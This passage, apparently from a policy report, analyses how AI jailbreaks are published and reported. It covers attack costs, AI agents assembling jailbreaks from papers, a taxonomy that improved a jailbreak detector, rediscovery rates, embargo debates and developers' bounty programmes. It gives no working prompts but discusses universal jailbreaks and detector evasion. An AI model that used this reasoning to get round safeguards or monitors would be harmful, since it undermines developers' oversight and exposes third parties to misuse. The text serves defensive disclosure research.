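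Biologists are considering a more selective system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's (NTI) *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access based on how risky a tool is, with criteria for legitimate users and ways to verify that users meet them. NTI argues that managed access also makes it possible to oversee how people use the tool once they have access. If chatbots used this system, most customers could ask ordinary questions, but only verified specialists could ask the most dangerous ones.

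Anthropic is already moving in this direction for computer security. It wants Claude Fable 5 to refuse some routine security tasks, such as testing a client's network by breaking into it, until Anthropic has better ways of limiting them to people it trusts. An ordinary customer with a jailbreak could still try to get past the refusal. If the developer instead kept the dangerous capability in a separate model, available only to verified users, a jailbreak for that model would be useless to anyone without an account. To get one, they would have to steal it or deceive the people who check applications.

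A staged release that lasts a few days has less effect. It delays attackers along with everyone else, and it helps mainly if the developer uses the time to test the safeguards or if the first users find weaknesses.

Controls on one company's model don't affect the alternatives. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that an attacker who meets a refusal will probably try other models until they find a weak one, give up or attract attention. Strict identity checks on Claude would do little to stop someone who could get the same help from Grok for a few hundred dollars, and they would not affect an attacker running a model offline. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in cyber skills, restricting today's best closed model denies those offline attackers equivalent help for about that long. Defenders can use some of that time to find and fix weaknesses with the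 better model.

### AI systems that read the literature

AI agents can search for papers, read them and write software, so they could reduce the cost of preparation. In the example above, an agent that cut preparation from $2,000 to $100 would lower the total cost of breaking Grok from $2,058 to $158, and of breaking Gemini from $2,278 to $378. Publications that contain only general descriptions would also be more useful to people who can't program, because the agent would supply the missing code.

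Nobody appears to have directly tested how well AI systems assemble jailbreaks from published research. The closest parallel comes from biology. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that coding agents could help people get around safeguards by modifying or building harmful biological AI tools themselves. If an agent can rebuild a tool from the paper that describes it, restricting access to the original achieves less. The AI Security Institute tested whether leading agents could re-create published biological tools from limited information.

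Jailbreaks may be easier or harder to assemble than biological tools. Many are just text, so there may be less to build. But a developer can patch its model against a jailbreak at any time, whereas a working biological tool will still work next month. An agent that only reads will also inherit the weaknesses of its sources, including success rates measured on old models. It can't develop the FAR.AI expert's sense of what currently works without practice, which requires querying models.

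The attacker must also find an agent that will help. The most capable closed models may refuse to assemble jailbreaks, which leaves weaker closed models or open-weight ones. This is probably a smaller obstacle than it sounds, since FAR.AI used a jailbroken open-weight model to write many of its harmful test requests.

If agents make it easy to assemble scattered information, compilations could become less valuable even as the overall risk rises. A list of the twelve techniques out of two hundred that still work saves a person weeks of reading, but saves an agent perhaps an hour. An agent that can query the model freely could also produce the list itself. Publications that supply a missing part would keep more of their value, because faster reading doesn't help an agent find a detail that no other source contains.

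An experiment could separate these effects. Testers would have the same agent try to jailbreak a model with a fixed number of queries, with and without a set of jailbreak publications, then repeat the comparison with larger query limits. If the publications helped a lot at 100 queries and hardly at all at 100,000, developers would know that the publications matter mostly to attackers with limited access. The testers would need the developer's agreement and would have to keep everything but the success rates private, to avoid giving anyone else a working jailbreak.

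## Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

A publication that saves an attacker work may also help a developer find and repair the weakness. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that decide which effect is larger. It followed a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages from 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews and news. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also took their arguments from that field. For example, two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and released their version to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the debate relied too heavily on lessons from software flaws.

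### What decides the balance

Publication makes little difference to attackers who would have discovered the method or heard about it from other attackers anyway, or to those who can't understand it or lack something else the attack needs. The attackers who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone": skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Unlike a description of a broad class of attacks, a working prompt extends this zone to beginners.

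How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the problem, how many people will work on it, whether a good fix exists, and how hard the fix is to spread. Software flaws are usually easy to fix, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs update themselves. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use, and the only complete remedy was to replace those systems.

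Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. This reason applies less well to jailbreaks, which exploit a digital system that its developer can sometimes change for everyone at once. The table applies their factors to software and to two kinds of model, including hosted models, which run only on their developers' servers.

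| Question | Software flaw | Jailbreak for a hosted model | Jailbreak for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Sometimes | Probably on weak models, at a high cost on strong ones | Probably, if they are skilled, since they can test without limit |
| Can defenders fix it? | Usually, and completely | They can block the prompt, but perhaps not the weakness behind it | Only in the next version |
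| How fast does the fix spread? | As fast as users install it | At once | It never reaches existing copies |

Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers who are deciding whether to publish a risky paper to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the common defences that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, or that the paper adds little to what is already public. Their advice suits aggregation risk because ten teams can each truthfully say that their own paper adds little, yet together publish everything an attacker needs. But one team's restraint achieves little if the other nine publish, so the advice makes more sense for a journal or consortium, which can set a norm that others follow.

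### The case for openness

A weakness exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and a safeguard that depends on attackers not knowing about it fails as soon as one of them finds out. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Swire, who argued that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers. Flaws in code are hard to keep secret, and programmers who know about them can repair them. An army, by contrast, hides its landmines because outsiders can teach it little about where to put them. In this comparison, a public chatbot is more like published code, since any customer can probe it and many will notice things its developer missed.

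Attackers also have their own sources. In *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, which tracks online threats, told IT Brew that jailbreaking was once a niche interest but now has a division of labour, in which people find methods on one platform, develop them together on another and sell them on a third. If criminals can buy jailbreaks privately, withholding a report may mostly keep it from defenders. But IT Brew gives no prices or sales figures, so we can't tell how many attackers the trade supplies. The trade also shows that some people would rather buy a jailbreak than find one themselves, and a good free one would save them the money.

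Independent researchers need evidence to check what developers and testers claim. A low attack success rate can mean that the model resists attacks well, that the attacks were weak or that the grader missed harmful replies, and an outsider who sees only the rate can't tell which. Measurement errors can be large, as the corrections to CVE-Bench showed.

Maple and colleagues agree that nobody should have to accept a developer's results on trust. MLCommons keeps the prompts, replies and scoring records from its jailbreak benchmark so that authorised auditors and researchers can examine them. The checks so far have included a member organisation's review of the attack code, which is useful but isn't an outside review. Controlled access also tends to favour researchers the publisher already knows.

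The last argument for openness is that publicity makes slow developers act. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, uses publicity this way. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the team will now publish the details of each flaw 90 days after reporting it, even if the software's maker has no fix. The deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. A security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* said Project Zero had removed a way for software makers to delay.

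Pressure can also distort a vendor's priorities. Vendors warned Project Zero that a harsh deadline could push them to fix the bugs it reported ahead of more severe ones, and that some might stop trying. An AI developer under similar pressure might block the published prompt and announce a fix without fixing the rest of the problem. Comparing how developers repair published and privately reported jailbreaks would show whether publicity leads to faster or more thorough repairs.

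### What a taxonomy did for a detector

Taxonomies have at least one measured benefit for defenders. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) tested whether its taxonomy of seven families helped GPT-5 recognise jailbreak attempts. The data came from a red-teaming challenge in which 48 master's students had two hours each to attack a small Italian language model. They produced 1,364 conversations, 185 of them successful. The test used 91 of the successful conversations, leaving out kinds of attack for which judging malicious intent was too subjective. GPT-5 read the user's side of each conversation, with and without the taxonomy in its instructions, and had to name the jailbreak technique or answer "benign".

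| | Detected with taxonomy | Missed with taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Detected without taxonomy | 58 | 2 |
| Missed without taxonomy | 13 | 18 |

The detection rate rose from 65.9 to 78.0 per cent. If the taxonomy had made no difference, a split as uneven as 13 gains and 2 losses would occur less than 1 per cent of the time.

All 91 conversations in the test were attacks, which is a serious gap. A detector that called everything a jailbreak would have scored 100 per cent, so the taxonomy may have made GPT-5 better at recognising attacks or only more likely to label any conversation an attack. Giarrusso and colleagues consider false alarms less serious than missed attacks, which is reasonable for a single conversation but harder to defend for a popular product. Suppose 1,000 of every million conversations are attacks and the taxonomy raises the false alarm rate from 1 to 3 per cent. For every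 million conversations, the detector would catch about 121 more attacks and wrongly flag about 20,000 more innocent conversations.

The team had also refined the taxonomy using observations from the same challenge, so it may fit these conversations unusually well. The improvement was largest, at 29.4 percentage points, for attacks that made the model state falsehoods, and minimal for requests about non-physical harm. GPT-5 remained poor at naming the techniques, identifying on average only 26 per cent of the correct families, up from 22 per cent.

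Even a perfect result would show that having a taxonomy helps a detector, but not that publishing one does, since a large developer could write its own and keep it private. Publication matters more to small companies that can't write their own, and to researchers who want to improve on other people's work. Weighing the two sides would take a matching experiment that measured how much the same taxonomy helps attackers.

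Attackers can also learn from detectors. Shevlane and Dafoe cite a test of Grover, a model that researchers built to study fake news, as a reason not to make a detector freely available. The fake articles that got past Grover's detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless the researchers retrained the detector on many of them.

### The case for restraint

The case for withholding jailbreaks is strongest for open-weight models. Publication normally helps defenders by prompting the developer to fix the model, but the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. It can use the report to improve its next model, but a private report would serve that purpose just as well. Withholding a jailbreak may do little to hinder skilled attackers, because they can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards. Publication most helps attackers who can run a model but can't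 retrain it.

A fix for one prompt may also leave the underlying weakness in place. A software patch normally corrects the faulty lines of code, so every attack that relies on them stops working. A developer who trains a model to refuse a published prompt may have taught it only to recognise the wording. If so, attackers can put the same idea in different words, as FAR.AI's testers usually did with public techniques. One of Shevlane and Dafoe's tests is whether a fairly superficial change could remove the weakness or whether it is part of how the system works. This varies between jailbreaks, and the person publishing one often won't know which is the case.

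Public test items create another problem because developers can train models on them. Suppose a model answers 40 per cent of the harmful requests in a public jailbreak test. After its developer trains it on the published prompts, the rate falls to 5 per cent, but it is still 38 per cent on new prompts of the same kinds. The public score now greatly overstates how much safer the model has become. Maple and colleagues warn that developers can tune a model to a public grader in the same way, and they cite the BenchRisk assessment, which found that most public benchmarks have "near-zero longevity".

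A private set of similar prompts would expose the difference. MLCommons already divides its general safety benchmark, which has over 24,000 prompts in each language, into a public practice set and a private official one. Private prompts alone would not reveal that a developer had trained a model to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests, so Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores. They also suggest telling developers in general terms how a model failed while keeping the test prompts private.

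When the evidence is poor, publishers have a good reason to start with less detail and add more later, because they cannot take back a prompt that thousands of people have copied.

### How often people find the same flaw

Withholding a method achieves little if attackers would soon find it themselves. RAND, an American research organisation, examined how often software flaws are rediscovered by studying a private collection of secret exploits, which are working attacks on such flaws. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* puts the chance that somebody else would find and reveal a given flaw at less than 1 per cent within 90 days, 5.7 per cent within a year, and 40 per cent over the collection's 14-year span.

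*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more overlap. In a set of more than 2,600 flaws, people had independently rediscovered 12.7 per cent. The rate was 10.8 per cent for Chrome and 21.9 per cent for Android. Earlier studies had put the rate between 1 and 9 per cent. These figures don't contradict RAND's, because they cover different software and periods.

Both studies probably undercount how often someone else finds the same flaw. According to The Intercept (2017), Jason Healey of Columbia University objected that RAND counted a flaw as found only when somebody made it public. This leaves out the discoveries that matter most, those made by criminals and spy agencies, who keep them secret.

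A flaw's severity may also affect how likely attackers are to find it. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, found that people rediscovered severe flaws more often than others, although Project Zero says severity doesn't change attackers' chances of finding a flaw. Honest researchers may look harder for severe flaws because they earn larger rewards, but attackers have much the same incentive.

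A rediscovery rate for jailbreaks would need careful reading. Suppose two teams search the same model independently. One finds 40 jailbreaks, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The standard estimate of the total is then:

total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

With only one jailbreak on both lists, the estimate would be about 1,200 jailbreaks. An attacker would rarely rediscover any particular one but would need to find only one of them, so withholding or patching a single jailbreak would do little to stop attackers. A low rediscovery rate therefore supports secrecy only if jailbreaks for that model are also hard to find. Developers that receive jailbreak reports could publish how many are duplicates without describing any of them.

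### The 2026 argument over embargoes

An embargo is an agreement to keep a flaw secret while somebody prepares a fix. It works only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime, and in 2026 open-source maintainers began to doubt that they could count on this. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) started a long mailing-list discussion by saying he was tempted to assume that others could trivially find any flaw a researcher had found with a language model. Stanley, who handles reports for large projects that allow embargoes of up to 90 days, wrote that their processes were "bursting at the seams".

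Other maintainers had seen the same flaws reported more than once. Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography for Red Hat's version of Linux, said that separate groups using language models were sending in the same flaws during the embargo. Greg KH saw duplicates on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, within the few days it took to merge a fix. Bachmeyer concluded that maintainers should refuse embargoes for flaws found with language models. He argued that secrecy slows the repair and that one malicious person with a similar model is enough to start an attack. Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer whom Allard quoted in the same discussion, wrote that embargoes "now play against security".

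Tarreau then wrote new rules for the kernel. Under these rules, developers should treat AI-assisted findings as public because several researchers tend to find them at the same time, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. Even under the general rule in the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, developers may hold back a finished fix for only 7 days, or exceptionally 14. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, similarly told people with AI-found bugs that somebody else had probably found them too, according to Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026).

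Other projects use severity to decide which reports to make public. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, praised curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, for moving low- and medium-severity reports to its public tracker. This eases the maintainers' workload and keeps the most harmful flaws private, though attackers may also look hardest for those.

Dahlman made the best defence of embargoes in his reply to Stanley on the first day. He distinguished flaws that many people could rediscover, such as one found with a small model on a desktop computer, from those that few could, such as one that took Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars of computing to find. He added that AI was speeding up discovery more than repair, and that dropping an embargo doesn't help get a fix written. Fox (2026), writing for Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, likewise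 argued that AI's speed shouldn't override a process that depends on people and trust.

Some maintainers now fix flaws in public but leave out the details that would show why the change matters. Yves-Alexis Perez, in a message that Greg KH quoted, objected that this also hides important fixes from the people who need to pass them on to users. Leaving out the details may not fool attackers for long, either. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, saw attempts to exploit a flaw on his own web server minutes after he proposed the fix in public. His AI agents could also find the flaw from only a rough description. This is one person's experience with one flaw, and he already knew there was something to find. But it suggests that a vague description can help someone with a capable agent much more than someone without one.

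Large organisations have mostly shortened their embargoes without abolishing them. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that Anthropic cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest, because it was seeing more rediscovery. Even when rediscovery is common, a short embargo usually ends before anyone else finds the flaw. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody else finds a flaw within 90 days, and that the risk is the same every day. The chance is then 29 per cent over 45 days, 21 per cent over 30 days and 5 per cent over 7 days.

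Maintainers may not be able to meet the shorter deadlines. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that messages to the security inbox of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from about nine a month to about 70. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins told ITPro's readers to expect maintainers to burn out and give up. If defenders are too busy to act on a report, publishing it sooner mainly helps attackers.

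The maintainers' evidence shows that duplicates have become common in large, heavily studied projects, but nobody in the discussion gave a rate to compare with the older ones. The evidence also comes from conventional software rather than AI models. A popular chatbot attracts at least as many people looking for weaknesses, so jailbreaks for weak models probably don't stay private for long either. For a strong model, finding a jailbreak may take months of skilled work, as it did for the AI Security Institute, and Dahlman's argument for keeping discoveries that take a lot of work private applies.

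### When each side is right

A rough formula combines the factors for a jailbreak that the developer hasn't yet fixed. It uses two ratios:

q = daily harm if the jailbreak stays unpublished ÷ daily harm if it is public

r = days until a fix if it is public ÷ days until a fix if it stays unpublished

Publishing before the fix reduces total harm only if it shortens the time to a fix by a larger factor than it increases the daily harm from attacks. Suppose a developer would take 60 days to fix a flaw reported privately but 15 days after publication, which is four times faster. If publication doubles the daily harm, attackers would do as much harm in 60 days of secrecy as in 30 days after publication, so publishing is better. If it increases the daily harm tenfold, they would do only as much in those 60 days as in 6 days after publication, so publishing is worse.

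Advocates of openness are right when a developer neglects private reports and attackers can already break its model easily. When the jailbreak is hard to find and the developer acts promptly on a private report, advocates of restraint are right, because publication would barely speed up the fix and the publisher loses little by waiting for it. Publication doesn't bring a fix any closer for existing open-weight copies. Publishing a working prompt for them can add to the harm, or make no difference if everyone likely to misuse it could already remove the safeguards.

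The formula covers one jailbreak and leaves out wider benefits, such as better detectors and checks on developers' claims. Many of those benefits require publishing only the broad class of attack and the aggregate results. This gives attackers less, so q stays closer to 1 and the case for openness is easier to make. Checking a specific claim may still require the prompts, which can be shared through controlled access. The advantage of publishing only the broad class would shrink if AI agents learned to rebuild jailbreaks from vague descriptions as easily as Madhavapeddy's agents found his flaw.

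## How jailbreaks are reported to developers

Keeping a jailbreak private does little to help defenders unless somebody tells the developer about it. The standard procedure in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. AI developers follow it for flaws in their software but only partly for jailbreaks.

### How coordinated disclosure works

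A researcher who finds a software flaw writes down the steps that reproduce it and sends them privately to the software's maker, the vendor. The vendor repeats the steps, judges how serious the flaw is and starts on a patch, and the two sides agree how long to keep the flaw secret. When the patch is ready, the vendor releases it with a public notice, and the researcher can publish the details and take credit. If the vendor does nothing, the researcher can publish once the deadline passes.

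Companies often build on the same code, so one flaw can affect dozens of vendors. A researcher can report such a flaw to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain that since 1988 CERT/CC has accepted reports, arranged fixes among all the affected vendors and published advisories once the fixes are out. This process prevents any single vendor from concealing a flaw.

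In *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*, Rai describes a case in which ordinary disclosure worked. Researchers at Hacktron AI, a security start-up, used a flaw in OpenAI's forum software to reach an employee's ChatGPT account and OpenAI's private code. They proved they had access by submitting a proposed change to the code, and did not explore anything sensitive. They reported their findings through OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays for such reports, and OpenAI fixed the flaws.

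### Where jailbreaks don't fit

The reporting procedure is simplest when a fault affects one vendor, anybody can reproduce it, and a single patch removes it. Jailbreaks often meet none of these conditions.

The same jailbreak can work on several companies' models even though the companies share no code. When shared software has a flaw, CERT/CC can look up who uses it. To find out which models a jailbreak works on, somebody has to try it on each one, and researchers who do that usually violate the developers' terms of use. It can also be unclear who should get the report, because many companies build their chatbots on another company's model and may not say which.

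A model's replies vary by chance, so an honest report can look false. If a jailbreak works 30 per cent of the time, a developer's employee who tries it three times has about a one in three chance of seeing it fail on every attempt (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting how many attempts they made and how many succeeded.

The hardest assumption to replace is that there will be a patch, because researchers and developers normally use its release to decide when they can publish. If a developer has blocked only one wording of a jailbreak and the researcher then publishes the full method, attackers may gain nearly as much as they would have before the fix.

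Vendors also have less commercial reason to pay for reports of jailbreaks than for reports of software flaws. A software flaw usually exposes the vendor's own data or customers, but a customer carries out a jailbreak in their own session, and the victims are more likely to be third parties.

### What vendors' policies cover

Piao, Woods and Li (2025) studied how 264 AI vendors handle reports in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They took the vendors from product lists by Gartner, a market research company, and searched for each vendor's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They found 168 policies or contact points. Two of the researchers independently classified a sample of 100 passages about AI and mostly agreed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). One of them then classified the rest.

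The study found no reporting channel at 96 of the vendors (36 per cent), and only 48 (18 per cent) mentioned AI flaws at all. Among companies that make their own models, about half mentioned AI flaws and only 8 per cent lacked a channel.

The table shows how often policies mentioned some types of flaw and how often they accepted reports of them. Model extraction means copying a model by studying its answers, and prompt injection means hiding instructions in material a model will read.

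| Type of flaw | Mentions | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 9 |
| Model extraction | 10 | 9 |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 |

Vendors were much more willing to receive reports of people stealing their models than of people misusing them. Meta excluded AI flaws that nobody could reproduce consistently. OpenAI's stated reason was that problems with a model's security were not separate faults it could fix directly. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

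Only 11 policies mentioned jailbreaking, so the acceptance rate of 27 per cent is a rough guide at best. The policies date from August 2025 or earlier. A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still act on a report, as the coding company Cursor has done. Piao and colleagues studied what vendors promised, and nobody has done a comparable study of how vendors handle the reports they receive.

### The routes open in 2026

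A year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found only two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had a concrete way to report jailbreaks. The table lists the two companies' main programmes.

| Programme | What it covers | Reward | Can the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Universal jailbreaks that get detailed biological threat information | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
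| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks that beat a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | A confidentiality agreement covers all findings |
| Anthropic, cyber | Cyber jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 | None | Yes, once both sides agree on timing |

Anthropic and OpenAI both require researchers to apply to join their biology programmes and sign a confidentiality agreement. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), participants get free access to a version of Anthropic's latest model and a set of harmful biological questions to test. They may disclose that the programme exists and that they take part, but little else. OpenAI started with a temporary bounty for GPT-5.5. In July OpenAI (2026) made it a permanent private programme, doubled the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 and extended it to GPT-5.6 and later models.

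Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that, as of November, OpenAI pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical software flaw in its main products, and up to $172,000 in total for an exceptional one. A universal biology jailbreak therefore earns more than most critical software flaws, though much less than the most valuable ones. The software programme is open to far more people. OpenAI also applied its new rates to reports still awaiting payment.

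Anthropic's cyber channel is much closer to ordinary coordinated disclosure. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, and researchers may tell other affected developers. Anthropic set up the channel after the US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5, days after its launch, over its cyber capabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why the cyber rules are more open than the biology ones. Another possible reason is that a leaked biology jailbreak could contribute to worse harm than a leaked cyber one.

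Google's separate bug bounty programme for AI products covers many kinds of flaw but not jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The article adds that Google had already paid researchers over $430,000 for flaws in its AI products when it launched the programme. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and asks people to report them through the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools. One let them mark a reply as unsafe but not describe the jailbreak, and they got no confirmation that anybody had read the report.

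FAR.AI's expert found 231 universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which makes Google's reluctance to pay for each jailbreak easier to understand. At $10,000 each, they would cost Google $2.3 million, and many would be slight variations on each other. Google could instead pay once for each distinct weakness, or accept reports without paying, as Anthropic does for cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also argue that fixes need not be slow, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

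Meta and SpaceXAI also exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. SpaceXAI directs people to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and he received only an automatic reply.

### The dispute over confidentiality

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it could cause serious harm, but they object that the biology agreements have no end date. Researchers who sign one may never be able to tell the public, a government or another developer about a jailbreak, even after it is fixed. The developer also grades the report by private rules, although it has an interest in playing down its own model's weaknesses. Researchers who won't sign have nowhere safe to send a biology jailbreak, and some publish on social media instead.

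They also suggest that developers may ignore reports because they fear lawsuits, since a record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. This is plausible, but an unanswered email could equally mean that nobody was reading the inbox. Both writers report jailbreaks themselves, so they have firsthand knowledge of the problems and would benefit from the changes they propose.

Developers have good reasons to want confidentiality. A participant who published the test questions would spoil the test and show attackers which questions the developer worries about. Some bounties test safeguards that no customer has seen yet, as Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes. Since a fix may be partial, details of a "resolved" jailbreak can still help someone find a variant. Secrecy also makes a jailbreak less dangerous. In its draft severity scale, Anthropic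 gives the lowest score for discoverability to a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

These reasons justify keeping prompts, harmful answers and test questions secret. They less clearly justify stopping a researcher from saying, a year after a fix, that a universal jailbreak existed, or from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that would keep prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers tell governments and other affected developers, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

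Anthropic's rules for software are already more open. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers its websites and other systems, asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to report it separately to each organisation. For flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* allows the company to publish as soon as a patch is out, without waiting for its 30- or 45-day deadline. A software patch makes publication safer than it would be for a jailbreak, so the rules needn't be identical, but this doesn't explain why a researcher should need permission to warn OpenAI.

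The clearest change to jailbreak reporting since Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 is the *Responsible Disclosure Policy* from Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The policy, dated 27 August, treats universal jailbreaks as security flaws. Transluce will normally tell the developer first and publish within 60 days, and it may also tell other developers whose models could be affected. It may withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially for open-weight models that nobody can patch. A confidentiality agreement with a developer can override all these terms, so the policy gives the public the least assurance when Transluce has the deepest access.

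OpenAI has changed how it reports flaws that AI finds in other people's software. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes its five-stage plan, which lets the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, a choice that researchers who report a biology jailbreak to OpenAI don't get.

### Who holds which pieces

Confidentiality agreements can prevent defenders from noticing a dangerous combination of techniques. Suppose one researcher reports a technique to Anthropic and another reports a different technique to OpenAI. Neither technique does much alone, but together they make a universal jailbreak for both companies' models. If the agreements bar each researcher from telling the other company, neither company has a reason to test the pair.

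Attackers don't have the pair either, unless they get the techniques some other way. Suppose each technique has a 30 per cent chance of reaching attackers within a year, through a research paper or their own experiments. If the two chances are independent, attackers have a 9 per cent chance of getting both. If the two researchers had published, the chance would be 100 per cent. Confidentiality is much safer than publication in this example, but private sharing between the companies would be safer still, because the companies could test the pair and fix the weakness while the attackers' chance stayed close to 9 per cent.

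The agreements restrict researchers much more than they restrict companies. Anthropic reserves the right to use, share or publish anything participants submit, so it could pass a jailbreak to a competitor at any time. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same weakness. If one developer fixes a shared weakness without telling the others, attackers can move to the other models.

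Bounties may also fail to attract the techniques that matter most in combination. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered its full reward to the first person whose single prompt got answers to all five test questions, with smaller awards for partial success at OpenAI's discretion. Someone who discovers a technique that only makes other jailbreaks work better can't count on being paid. They could publish it for academic credit instead, and attackers could then combine it with other techniques. Developers who worry about combinations could offer a fixed reward for such techniques.

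A developer can collect and test public techniques as FAR.AI did, so defenders are not at a disadvantage with those. But a developer can't see what its competitors have learned from private reports about which techniques still work. Similar knowledge seems to account for much of the advantage that FAR.AI's expert had over random search. Developers could share this knowledge by ranking broad classes of techniques, without sending each other any prompts.

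### Ways to share reports

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has an agreement for its members to share information of this sort. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use it routinely for jailbreak data and fixes, and to publish how much they use it. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether each developer has one piece of the information or most of it. The agreement also doesn't give researchers anywhere to send a report. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that the forum released in November. The scale could at least help members describe a jailbreak's severity in the same terms.

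In July 2026, Longpre and colleagues released FLARE-AI, a reporting system designed around the needs of the researchers who report. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and found that many AI researchers didn't know which reporting channels existed. Of the twelve existing systems they compared, eight coordinated with other organisations and only three accepted anonymous reports. FLARE-AI requires answers to six questions and suggests recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases, including CERT/CC.

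This saves researchers from filling in a separate form for each company, but it can't make a company respond. It also doesn't release researchers from confidentiality agreements, so many of the most serious biology jailbreaks may never be reported through it. Longpre and colleagues tested prototypes with security researchers but have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

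Sending a working jailbreak to more people also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it before a fix, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 per cent with five recipients and about 18 per cent with twenty. Researchers should therefore send the full prompt only to developers who can use it to fix something. A general description is enough for an incident database.

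An independent clearinghouse would go further than either of these. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) were concerned that researchers often report a flaw to one developer, or to nobody, and proposed a "Disclosure Coordination Center" that would pass standard reports to everyone affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's version would also check who is submitting, grade every jailbreak by the same rules and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once. After a limited embargo, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund that developers contribute to, and release statistics on how long each developer took to fix its models.

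A clearinghouse would help with aggregation risk mainly because it would see reports from many researchers about many models. It could test whether two minor findings are dangerous together before anybody publishes either, which no single developer or researcher can do now. It could also notice when two teams planned to cut different passages from reports on the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't list these checks among the clearinghouse's tasks, which would require skilled testers and the developers' permission.

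Mozilla's 0DIN already does something similar on a commercial scale. It pays for jailbreaks of many companies' models and tries its whole collection on new ones. 0DIN claims in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* that it had eleven jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 before the one that made the news. This is the company's own account of its product, but if it is right, a collection can reveal weaknesses that a developer's bounty has missed.

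### The risk of a central store

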